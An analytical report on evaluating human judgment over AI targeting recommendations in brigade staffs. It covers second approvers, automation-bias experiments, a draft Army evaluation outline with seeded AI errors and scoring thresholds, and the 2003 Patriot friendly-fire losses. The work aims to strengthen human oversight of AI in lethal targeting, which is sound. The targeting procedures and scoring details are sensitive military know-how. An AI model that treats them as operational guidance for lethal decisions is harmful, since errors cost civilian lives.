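| Procedure | Detail the unit must supply | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Threshold | Any estimated civilian death, or any target identified only by AI |
| | Rank and role | A major or above from outside the targeting cell |
| | Maximum delay | 20 seconds if the target is about to move, otherwise 10 minutes |
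| | Record | Name, time, source checked and decision |
| Bias flag | Who may raise it | Anyone in the cell |
| | Categories | Unknown origin, partner-provided, updated in the last 30 days |
| | Form | A line in the target record that the commander must initial |
| | When to hold a review afterwards | Every flagged strike that may have harmed civilians, and one in ten of the rest |

The article's list should also cover what happens if the second approver does not answer in time. If silence counts as consent, a staff can meet the rule by asking someone who is unavailable. The safer default is not to strike unless the commander has authorized it in advance.

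The flag also needs narrower categories. In the article's opening scene, a partner nation supplied the model, so all of the model's recommendations would carry flags and officers would soon stop noticing them. The unit could record the partner's involvement once, at the start of the shift, and keep the flag for problems with particular recommendations.

Reporting on Minab suggests that a warning may achieve little if it does not stop the strike. CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings to re-verify the intelligence were built into the target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab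 school strike, report reveals* (2026).

These accounts rely on unnamed sources. Semafor's sources blame analysts who, earlier in the process, missed changes in satellite images. But if CNN's account is right, another warning label would not have saved the school. A stronger measure would require anyone who wants to bypass a warning to refer the decision, with a reason, to a second person who can say no.

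### Whether a second person adds scrutiny

A second approver helps only if he assesses the recommendation himself. Suppose each of two officers catches 60% of wrong recommendations and either can stop a strike. If they judge independently, both miss 16% of the errors (40% of 40%), so the pair catches 84%. If the second simply follows the first, the pair still catches 60%, and the second approval adds only delay. Independent judgment also leads the pair to reject more correct recommendations. If each officer wrongly rejects 6.7% of them, the pair rejects about 13%.

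The most direct experiment on this had discouraging results. *Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report for NASA, compared 48 students who worked alone on a simple flight simulation with 48 pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map points, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

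Skitka also found that neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor telling students that they must verify it had a measurable effect. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those given normal training, but they were no better at noticing events the aid had missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result suggests that training can at least reduce how often people follow wrong instructions.

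The experiment may understate what a good second approver could do. The second student had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the first could press the buttons. Both saw the aid's instruction at the same time, so neither formed a view without it. A busy major who glances at a target that a colleague has already approved is in much the same position. He would be better placed with a separate source, no other work for those twenty seconds and the power to stop the strike, but he might still side with the machine. The tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' datasets did so more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

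A brigade can measure how much its own second approvers defer to the first. The control team gives second approvers a set of wrong recommendations, half marked as approved by a first officer and half unmarked. If they catch 60% of the unmarked errors and 20% of the marked ones, they are mostly deferring to their colleague. Hiding the first decision until the second officer has recorded his own would remedy this. The control team must supply the marked cases itself, because in a normal exercise too few errors would get past the first officer to give a useful figure.

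### Referring everything and referring nothing

An officer can avoid blame for wrong decisions by referring every decision to the commander. Suppose 40 recommendations arrive in an hour, 8 of them need the commander's decision, and each referral takes the commander three minutes. If the officer refers all 40, the commander can deal with only 20 in that hour, which may not include all 8.

| Staff | Needed referrals made | Needless referrals | Commander's time required | Needed cases he decides |
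|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everything | 8 of 8 | 32 of 32 | 120 minutes | About 4 |
| Refers nothing | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | None | 0 |
| Refers selectively | 7 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 33 minutes | 7 |

The staff that refers everything makes every needed referral, but if the important cases are spread evenly through the queue, about half expire before the commander reaches them. The commander could keep up by spending 90 seconds on each case, but then the most important decisions would get no more attention than the routine ones. The staff that refers nothing looks fast and decisive, but it has made eight decisions that someone else should have made.

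An evaluator therefore needs both rates, as with catches and false rejections. The control team decides beforehand which cases require referral, using the legal limits, the commander's delegation of authority and the referral rule. Cases close to the break-even point should count toward neither rate, because an officer who refers a case with a 6% chance of error when the break-even point is 5% has not shown better judgment than one who decides it.

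### Rank and command climate

An officer can open a drone feed or reject a recommendation without speaking to anyone. To refer, pause or refuse, she usually has to interrupt someone more senior, who may want the strike to go ahead and may also write her performance report. Her skill with the software doesn't help much with that. Having to interrupt a superior is the main reason to expect rank to affect escalation more than verification or override, although no experiment described here has compared the three directly.

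The National Academies' *Workload Transition* notes that the chain of command may help or hinder a crew under stress in passing on information. With clear ranks, an officer knows whom to call. But Pfaff argues that hierarchical roles, sequential staff processes and prescriptive rules make a staff good at producing action and less good at revising its picture of the situation. An officer who says the picture is wrong when the order is half written is working against that process.

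Leaders also signal which kind of mistake they mind more. In a speech to senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned "stupid rules of engagement" and said he wanted to reform the Pentagon's whistleblower system, according to Just Security. He repeated the phrase at a news conference on March 2, 2026, two days after the Minab strike. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) linked his remarks to a year in which, it said, the department had weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance with the law of war. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders check that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists.

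Hegseth argues that restrictive rules get in the way of winning, and officers had complained about slow approvals for years before he took office. None of these sources measured whether staffs now refer fewer decisions. However, officers can no longer consult the specialists whose positions were cut, and a captain who has heard the speech seems likely to think harder before asking a colonel to wait.

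Telling officers they are accountable is not a reliable way to make them double-check automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated airline flights with faulty automation, and making some of them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers did not create that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to have it.

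### Testing whether juniors speak up

If a junior officer says nothing about a bad target, the evaluator can't tell whether she missed the problem or was afraid to mention it. To find out, he can ask everyone in the cell to write down any doubts privately before the discussion. If her note reads "record is from 2015" and she then stays silent, she verified the target well but the staff failed to draw out her doubt. Across several exercises, the share of written doubts that someone says aloud directly measures how freely the staff speaks. Evaluators should collect the notes at the time because later recollections can be wrong. The pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

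The control team can also test whether pressure from the commander stops junior officers from objecting. It gives a junior officer the only evidence that a target is wrong, and in half of the cases the commander first announces that he wants the target destroyed within ten minutes. If juniors object in 14 of 20 cases without the announcement and in 8 of 20 with it, the commander's rank is probably suppressing objections, though the gap could still be due to chance with so few cases. The real commander should make the announcement, not a role player, because he writes the juniors' performance reports. Evaluators should score his decisions in other cases, where he doesn't know what the control team has planted.

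The scoring has to protect the person who objects. A junior staff member who raises a doubt and gives a factual reason should get a GO even if the recommendation turns out to be right. Needless interruptions should count toward the rate for the whole staff. If one officer objects to everything, a trainer can work on that with her in ungraded drills, but her name should stay off any form that reaches the people who write her performance report.

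The commander should be graded separately on whether he acknowledges the subordinate's doubt, asks what evidence supports it, and states a decision and a reason. He can overrule her and still get a GO, as long as the strike is lawful and his reason answers her evidence. If he tells her to stop wasting time, he gets the NO GO.

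## A worked outline for a brigade staff and how it would be scored

The measures for checking, overriding and referring AI recommendations can all go on one form. The draft below is for a brigade staff that uses a language-model tool to draft courses of action and nominate targets. Parts of the Army already work similarly. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then decided whether to order a fire mission.

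The layout and most of the rating thresholds come from *Training and Evaluation Outline Report*, the Army's outline for the targeting process at a corps, two levels above a brigade.

### The draft outline

This is an illustrative draft written for this reference. No Army proponent has reviewed it, and the tool and its error rate are imaginary.

> **Task:** Decide on AI recommendations in planning and targeting (brigade staff). **Conditions:** The brigade is defending against a hybrid threat, and all eight operational variables are present. Division has issued its order. Over 24 hours, including one night, version 4.2 of a language-model tool gives the staff 98 target nominations and two draft courses of action. In testing, 5% of its recommendations contained a serious error. The tool lists the reports it used and their dates, but shows no images. It does not use the brigade's drone feeds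 or patrol reports, which the staff can see. Nobody may adjust the model during the exercise. The network fails for two hours. The legal adviser is in the command post, and the commander can answer within five minutes. The operations officer may approve strikes that put no civilians at risk. The commander decides on all others. **Standard:** The staff exercises appropriate human judgment over AI recommendations, in accordance with the law of war, the rules of engagement, the commander's guidance and the unit's standing operating procedure. To be rated "trained", it must meet every threshold in that column of the evaluation matrix.

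| Step | Performance measure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | 1a. Before the first recommendation, the commander states which approvals he keeps and how he weighs a wrong strike against a lost target | Leader |
| | 1b. The staff records the tool's version, tested error rate and data sources | |
| 2. Verify | 2a. In at least 18 of 20 decisions picked at random, the staff compared the critical claims with a source the tool did not use and recorded a detail found only there, or recorded that no such source was available | Critical |
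| | 2b. Section chiefs tell whoever decides which critical claims remain unchecked | Leader |
| 3. Accept, change or reject | 3a. The staff keeps at least 4 of 5 seeded errors out of the products it sends for approval or action | Critical |
| | 3b. The staff wrongly rejects no more than 9 of the 95 correct recommendations | Critical |
| 4. Refer | 4a. The staff refers every case that the law or the commander's delegation requires, in time for an answer | Critical |
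| | 4b. The staff makes no more than 6 needless referrals | |
| 5. Decide and stop | 5a. For each referred case, the commander gives a decision and a reason that answers the evidence | Critical, leader |
| | 5b. When new evidence makes an approved strike unlawful, the staff cancels it before the deadline and gets confirmation from the firing unit | Critical |
| 6. Work without the tool | 6a. The operations officer keeps planning and targeting going while the network is down | Leader |
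| | 6b. The staff reports a recurring fault, with an example and the tool's version, to someone who can warn other users | |

The task evaluation matrix turns the marks into a rating.

| Criterion | Trained | Practiced | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders present | 75% or more | 60–74% | Under 60% |
| Soldiers present | 80% or more | 60–79% | Under 60% |
| External evaluation | Yes | No | No |
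| GO on all measures | 80% or more | 65–79% | Under 65% |
| GO on critical measures | All | Fewer than all | Fewer than all |
| GO on leader measures | 85% or more | 75–84% | Under 75% |

Measure 3b is critical because otherwise a staff could reject all 100 recommendations, pass 3a and still reach 80% overall. Measure 4a is critical partly because the Army's corps outline treats the legal adviser's support to the targeting team as critical.

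The network failure also has a precedent in the corps outline, which calls for some practice with degraded networks. The ban on adjusting the model is needed because the Army may soon let units do so. An Army official told Heininger that the service wants developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in the field. A staff that did this halfway through an evaluation would finish it with a different model from the one it started with.

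The staff's copy of the outline should give percentages for 3a and 3b instead of counts, so it doesn't reveal the number of seeded errors. Evaluators should not mark a critical measure N/A, so if a strike that needs canceling never comes up, the control team has to stage one.

### One staff's score

Suppose an imaginary brigade staff has 60 authorized soldiers, 16 of them leaders. It brings 52 soldiers and 13 leaders to an external evaluation.

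Before the first recommendation arrives, the commander says that he will personally decide on any strike that might harm civilians, and that he would rather lose ten targets than hit one clinic. The intelligence officer writes the tool's version, error rate and data sources on a board. The staff gets a GO on both measures in step 1.

For step 2, the evaluator picks 20 decisions at random. The records for 18 of them cite a drone feed or patrol report and a detail from it, such as fresh tracks leading into a tree line. The other two records only repeat the tool's wording. Eighteen is just enough for a GO on 2a. The section chiefs list unchecked claims whenever they present a nomination, which earns a GO on 2b.

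Step 3 goes less well.

| Seeded error | What the staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A course of action relies on an intelligence report that does not exist | A planner searched the archive and removed the claim | Catch |
| The tool assigns a strike to a battery that has moved out of range | The fire support officer chose another battery | Catch |
| The tool nominates a pumping station that supplies only civilians | The legal adviser objected and the staff dropped it | Catch |
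| The tool lists a food depot as an ammunition store, which it used to be | An analyst rejected it, but it stayed on the target list | Miss |
| The tool puts today's date on a sighting from two days ago | Nobody opened the original report | Miss |

The staff kept out three of the five errors, so it gets a NO GO on 3a. It wrongly rejected 6 of the 95 correct recommendations, which is within the limit for 3b.

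In step 4, the staff refers all four cases that require it, early enough to get answers. It also refers nine that it could have decided itself, three more than the limit, and gets a NO GO on 4b. In step 5, the commander answers each referral with a decision and a relevant reason. When ambulances pull up at a target he has already approved, the staff cancels the strike, and the battery confirms the cancellation 40 seconds before the planned launch. In step 6, the staff works from paper maps during the network failure and produces five sound nominations. It also warns division that the tool keeps listing one bridge under two names. The staff gets a GO on all four measures in steps 5 and 6.

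| Criterion | Result | Column of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders present | 13 of 16, or 81% | Trained |
| Soldiers present | 52 of 60, or 87% | Trained |
| External evaluation | Yes | Trained |
| All measures | 10 of 12, or 83% | Trained |
| Critical measures | 5 of 6 | Practiced |
| Leader measures | 4 of 4 | Trained |

The evaluator rates the staff "practiced" because it failed one critical measure. The needless referrals took up the commander's time but do not affect the rating.

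### Why good officers can make a failing staff

Nobody who handled the food depot target did a bad job. At 2:00 a.m. the fire support officer copied the current target list onto a slide, as the unit's procedure required. The slide cited an independent source, a patrol report of army trucks outside the building. At 2:10 an analyst checked the drone feed, saw civilians lining up with sacks, and rejected the target in the tool. At 2:15 the operations officer read the slide, which did not include the rejection. It listed a confirmed military target with no civilians reported nearby, and he approved it within his authority.

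The failure here was in how these officers worked together, which individual scores don't measure, so each of them could still earn a GO on an individual task. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0* (2021) classes staff tasks as individual tasks, with "Perform Duties as a Member of a Battalion Staff" as its example. Individual skill still matters, since an analyst who can't read a drone feed won't catch anything.

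Suppose that removing a bad target takes three actions by three people: the analyst spots the error, the fire support officer deletes the target from the list, and the operations officer tells the firing unit. If each of them gets it right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the staff removes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of bad targets. With five people in the chain, it removes 59%. A commander who averaged the individual scores would get 90% in both cases and think the staff much better than it is.

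An evaluator should therefore score the staff on what leaves the command post, which is why measure 3a counts errors in the final products. The evaluator should still keep the individual scores to identify what to fix. If the analyst had missed the civilians, she would need practice with drone feeds. Since she saw them, the staff needs a faster way to record rejections on the target list, such as a rule that the operations officer checks the live list before approving anything from a slide.

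Conversely, a staff may pass because one excellent legal adviser catches what everyone else misses, and its rating would then depend on her being on duty.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If the analyst's rejection had reached the slide, the staff would have caught four errors out of five and earned a "trained" rating. A rating that depends on a single error is partly a matter of luck. The binomial formula shows how much:

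Chance of passing = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here *n* is the number of seeded errors, *k* is the number the staff must catch, and *p* is the staff's true catch rate, the share of errors it would catch over a very long series of exercises. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* errors out of *n*.

For a staff that truly catches half of all errors, there are 32 equally likely patterns of catches and misses across five errors. Five of these have exactly four catches and one has five, so the staff passes 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. For a staff that catches 80% of errors, the chance of passing is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 74%.

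| Pass mark | Chance of passing if the staff truly catches 50% | Chance of passing if it truly catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% |
| 16 of 20 | Under 1% | 63% |

With the draft's mark of 4 out of 5, nearly one weak staff in five passes and about one good staff in four fails. Both outcomes are much less common with a mark of 14 out of 20, partly because the mark drops from 80% to 70%. If the proponent used 20 errors and kept the mark at 80%, more than a third of good staffs would fail, because a staff whose true rate is right at the mark will often score just below it. The proponent should first decide how good a staff has to be, then set the mark somewhat below that level and use enough errors to keep weak staffs from passing.

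The other critical measures make the top rating even harder to earn. Suppose the staff that catches 80% of errors also has a 95% chance of a GO on each of the other five critical measures. If the results are independent, it passes all six only 57% of the time with 5 seeded errors and 71% of the time with 20.

The formula also assumes, not quite correctly, that every error is equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. A staff that never opens original reports will miss every error that can be found only there, so its score depends heavily on which errors the control team chooses. The team should plant the same mix of errors for each staff, or at least a mix of similar difficulty.

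Seeding 20 errors would take four exercises like this one. If the staff spends an average of six minutes on each recommendation, the draft's 100 recommendations take 10 hours. At the same 5% error rate, the control team would need 400 recommendations to plant 20 errors, and the staff would need 40 hours to review them. The form has room for four exercises, since the summary block in the Army's corps outline has columns for four iterations of a task, and an evaluator could add up the errors across them. But many brigade staffs don't finish the training they already have. By the fourth exercise, some officers would also have left the staff, and the vendor might have replaced the model.

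The control team could bring the total back to 10 hours by making 20% of recommendations wrong, but the staff would probably score better than it would with the real tool, because people notice common errors more easily than rare ones.

A two-stage test is a reasonable compromise. A staff passes if it catches all five errors in the first exercise and fails if it catches two or fewer. If it catches three or four, it does a second exercise with five more errors and passes if it catches at least eight of the ten overall. A staff with a true catch rate of 50% would then pass only 7% of the time, and a staff with a rate of 80% would pass 70% of the time. The stronger staff would face about eight errors on average, or 16 hours of work, but would still fail too often, so commanders who have time for 20 errors should use 20.

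### Collecting the evidence

The tool's log is the easiest evidence to collect. It can record when a recommendation appeared, which reports the officer opened, what she decided and whether anyone changed the decision later. But one system's log may not be enough. In the food depot case, the tool's log shows a correct rejection at 2:10 and nothing else of interest. The evaluator would find the failure only by comparing that time with the one on the slide. The control team should collect logs from every system the staff uses and set all the clocks to the same time beforehand.

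The corps outline already requires the intelligence staff to send target recommendations to the fire support element in an eleven-item report. The items include the sensor type, the time of detection, the possible location error, and the dwell time, which is how long the target is likely to stay in place. A brigade would only have to add the tool's version and the independent source that someone checked.

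A log records that an officer opened the drone feed but not whether she looked at it, so the evaluator needs observers. In an Army study of helicopter crews in simulators, raters in a separate room followed the crews' radio traffic, an overhead view of the battle and the view from the cockpit without interrupting. Evaluators of a brigade staff could use a similar room with copies of the staff's screens. Since one person can't follow several conversations at once, each observer should take one or two steps of the outline.

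Audio recordings are most useful for referrals, unchecked claims and the commander's reasons. Command posts are noisy, so recording headsets will usually work better than a microphone in the room. The evaluator can review four minutes around each of the 5 seeded errors, the 4 required referrals and the 20 sampled decisions, which takes just under two hours instead of the full 24.

The last source is the officers themselves. *Beyond Happy Hour* (Phillips, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rating military decision-making, warns that asking people why they made their decisions takes too much time. That is true of 100 decisions, but an evaluator could ask about five or six. Some should be decisions the staff got right, so that a question doesn't hint at a mistake. The evaluator should ask before anyone learns the correct answers. "What would have made you reject this?" is a better question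 than "Did you check it?", which invites a yes.

The answers can explain a mark but shouldn't overturn firmer evidence. If an officer remembers checking the drone feed at 2:10, but the log shows that nobody had it open, she gets a NO GO for that check.

### Whether two evaluators would agree

Measures 3a and 3b need little interpretation because the control team has an answer key. Others, especially 2b and 5a, require more judgment from the evaluator. If two competent evaluators would mark them differently, the staff's rating depends on which one does the scoring.

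The most detailed Army figures come from the helicopter study, *Validation and Evaluation of Army Aviation Collective Performance Measures* (Bink, Dean and colleagues, 2014), in which experienced pilots rated crews on up to 115 measures. Each measure had a scale from 1 to 5, with descriptions of low, middling and high performance. Two or more raters scored 15 of the missions at the same time, which produced 544 pairs of ratings.

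| Difference between the two ratings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Half a point or one point | 43% |
| One and a half or two points | 20% |
| More than two points | 8% |

Bink and colleagues emphasize that 72% of the pairs were within one point of each other. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.13 for exact agreement, which is slight, and 0.66 for agreement within one point, which they call substantial.

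The second figure is less reassuring than it seems. The scale allowed half points, so raters had nine possible scores, and two people picking scores at random would land within one point of each other 48% of the time. Raters within one point of each other can also disagree about whether a crew passes. If a GO requires a 3, a rater who gives a 2.5 and one who gives a 3.5 count as agreeing, but only the second would give the crew a GO.

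Agreement also varied with what the raters had to judge. They were within a point of each other 90% of the time on whether the wingman confirmed that he had detected the target, which is something specific said aloud. Agreement fell to 50% on whether the crew considered the ground commander's intent and to 45% on whether it discussed changes to the mission. The raters also agreed only half the time on whether the crew identified the location of friendly forces "using all sources available", the measure most like verification. Each figure comes from 8 to 11 pairs, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense. A rater can't tell whether a crew used all available sources without knowing which ones were available. The AI outline avoids this problem by listing the sources in its conditions.

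The raters had unusually little preparation, with no more than about five minutes of training before a mission, and unit leaders sometimes told them to pay attention to something else. Phillips and colleagues report a much better result with similar scales when raters first spent 60 minutes on training and practice. Their intraclass correlation was 0.90, meaning roughly nine-tenths of the variation in scores came from real differences in performance and the rest from the raters and chance. But the sample was only 15, the paper does not describe that validation in detail, and Phillips and her colleagues develop such scales for a living. They have made versions for battalion staffs, but they caution that each new scale needs its own validation.

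We can't credit the extra 55 minutes with the whole difference, because the two groups used different scales and statistics. Still, an hour of practice is short compared with a 24-hour exercise. Evaluators could spend it marking recorded cases separately and then discussing where they differed.

A third study observed a command team in a battle simulation, a setting closer to the work of a brigade staff. *Development of a Methodology for Assessing Military Team Processes* tested 43 items covering ten aspects of teamwork, using observers who were not experts in the subject. Six of the ten aspects met the study's tests of reliability and validity, but agreement between observers remained a problem.

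Two evaluators can agree on most measures and still rate the same staff differently. Suppose they agree 90% of the time on each of the six critical measures. If their disagreements are independent, they will give the same marks on all six only 53% of the time. One critical NO GO is enough to lose the "trained" rating, so a single disagreement can change the result.

A proponent could reduce this risk by having two evaluators mark 2b and 5a separately and by describing what each level of performance looks like. In one of the helicopter measures, a crew got the lowest score if it never asked the ground commander for clearance to fire, a middling score if it asked but wasn't ready to shoot, and the highest score if it got ready while waiting. Measure 5a could have a similar scale:

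- 1: the commander gives no reason, or repeats the tool's recommendation
- 3: he gives a reason based on the evidence in front of him
- 5: he also answers the doubt that led to the referral, and says what new information would change his mind.

A score of 3 or more would count as a GO. The evaluators should record their separate scores next to the agreed one, so the commander can see whether the rating was close.

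### Checking exercise scores against real strikes

A staff that does well in an exercise might still do badly in a war. The Australian article published on The Cove proposes a record that could reveal this. After every strike that began with an AI recommendation, the unit would record the model, its confidence, the "verification artefacts" (saved evidence of what people checked) and any flag on the training data. Higher headquarters would combine the records from several units and use them to improve doctrine.

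Most of these items match something in the draft outline, but a few additions would make the comparison much more useful.

| Item | In the proposed record? | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model and confidence | Yes; add the version and tested error rate | 1b |
| Evidence of verification | Yes; add the source and the time someone opened it | 2a |
| Training-data flag | Yes; add who saw it before the strike | 2b |
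| Time from recommendation to decision | No | None, but needed to compare the pace |
| Who referred the decision, and when the answer came | No | 4a |
| What the strike actually hit | No | 3a |

The time taken to decide matters because people argue about it afterwards. The article recounts reports that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from Lavender, a system used in the war in Gaza, after about twenty seconds each. The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected figures in the original reporting as baseless. Reliable time stamps would at least settle how long the approvals took.

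The most important addition is what the strike hit, because the unit can then compare its errors in combat with those its exercise score predicts. Suppose a tool's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time, and in exercises a staff caught 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejected 5% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 real recommendations, 50 would be wrong, and the staff would approve 10 of those along with about 900 correct ones. About 1% of the strikes would therefore be expected to hit the wrong thing.

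If the records show 4% instead, the problem could be the staff or the tool. The staff may be catching only about 25% of errors under the strain of combat. Or it may be catching errors as well as before while the tool is wrong about 17% of the time, perhaps because the enemy has changed its tactics. The first problem calls for more training, and the second for a better tool or less use of it.

The proposed record covers only strikes, so it cannot separate these explanations. It omits every recommendation the staff rejects, whether the staff was right or let a real launcher go. Units would have to keep a similar record for at least a random sample of rejected recommendations, say one in ten, and have someone find out later what was there. That is often difficult in war, and even after a strike, a unit may never learn what it hit.

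A single brigade would also need a long time to notice a change. At an error rate of 1%, two or three wrong strikes in a hundred could be bad luck. This is a good reason to combine records at a higher headquarters, as the article suggests, provided the units use the same version of the tool.

The article bases the record on command responsibility, the legal doctrine under which commanders can be held responsible for violations by their subordinates. Officers may therefore write their entries with a future investigation in mind. Times and sources copied automatically from the system's log would be harder to embellish than a paragraph written the next morning.

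The article leaves each unit to decide who calls a review, how long to keep the records, how often to send them up the chain of command and how the findings reach the people who write doctrine. The findings should also go to the exercise control team. If most of the tool's recorded mistakes now involve vehicles under camouflage nets, the team should include a few mistakes of that kind among the seeded errors for the next staff to go through the outline.

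## What a passing grade does and does not show

Suppose the imaginary brigade staff repeats its exercise, keeps all five seeded errors out of its products and earns a "trained" rating. Strictly, the rating means only that the staff met every threshold once, under the listed conditions. Its commander, or a member of Congress, will want to conclude that the staff exercises appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That conclusion holds only if:

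- the measures capture judgment
- the staff behaves in operations as it did in the exercise
- the tool, the people and the enemy stay much the same.

### Whether the measures capture judgment

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Army researchers Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) defined "positive human control" as basing a decision to fire on "conscious problem solving and discernment", not on uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. This definition can serve as a check on the measures.

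The draft outline for a brigade staff meets this definition fairly well, because a staff has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones to pass. It can't pass by accepting everything, rejecting everything or guessing. A staff that rejected 9% of recommendations at random would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of catching at least four of five errors.

A passing grade covers only part of judgment. Hawley and his coauthors distinguish a task standard from a competency, which refers to the whole job. A staff could pass every measure in the outline and still choose poorly between two lawful plans, because the evaluator scores only how the staff made the choice. The staff could also become good at spotting errors that look planted.

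A passing rating cannot show that anyone exercised judgment before a particular strike. A staff that catches 80% of wrong recommendations misses one in five, and its rating is the same whether or not it caught the error in a given case. Only the record of the strike itself, including the source someone checked and the reason for the decision, can show what happened.

Transfer, the trainers' term for whether exercise behavior carries over to operations, is harder to judge. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues rarely changed their answers to follow wrong advice about aircraft, but they were only taking a survey. A case in which trained crews used an automated weapon in war provides better evidence.

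### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Its software tracks and classifies objects on radar. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

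The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defense.

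After that, some units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before the system fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this went wrong. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his units to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

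The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had met the Army's standard. The British inquiry called the crew "fully trained", and US Central Command found that it had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British inquiry also found that the training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the sky.

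Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army Research Laboratory's review of the losses, explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* how the Army missed this. He found that evaluators checked only whether crews and units performed routine drills satisfactorily. Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders. He quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which criticized "rote drills" that took the place of high-level judgment. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

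Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral observer. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, also listed training among the causes. The board described a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

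Suppose the software recognizes every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so about 30% of its missile warnings would be wrong. In an exercise with nine missiles and 90 friendly flights, the chance of even one false alarm is under 1%. A crew could train on such exercises for years without seeing the system raise a false alarm.

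The crews' training carried over to combat. They reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as their instructors had taught them. The failure was in what the Army had chosen to teach and score. That is a reason to take great care with an outline for AI recommendations, because staffs may well do in war whatever earns them a GO.

### What the Army changed

Hawley recounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army gave operators more control over the weapon by adding a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent for each engagement. Trainers added scenarios like the 2003 incidents and taught crews how to query the system about its classifications. The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change.

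Training improved less. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its scheduled training events but did not meet the performance objectives for individuals and crews. During the test, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still frequent. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School then tried a different method on soldiers from an operational unit, with expert instructors and deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on hard cases with feedback. The results were good. Units bought some of the equipment, but the Army did not reorganize its training around the method.

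Evaluations can repeatedly expose poor training, but improving it requires funding. In fiscal year 2014, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix it, and that managers had accepted the risk to the next operational test. When that test took place in 2017, DOT&E again found training inadequate and noted that the same had been true in three earlier tests.

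### Ceremony and training to the test

Critics of a written standard can point to air defense systems like Patriot, which have had to operate under "positive human control" for decades. According to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined that requirement, yet officials and developers confidently said they met it, even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

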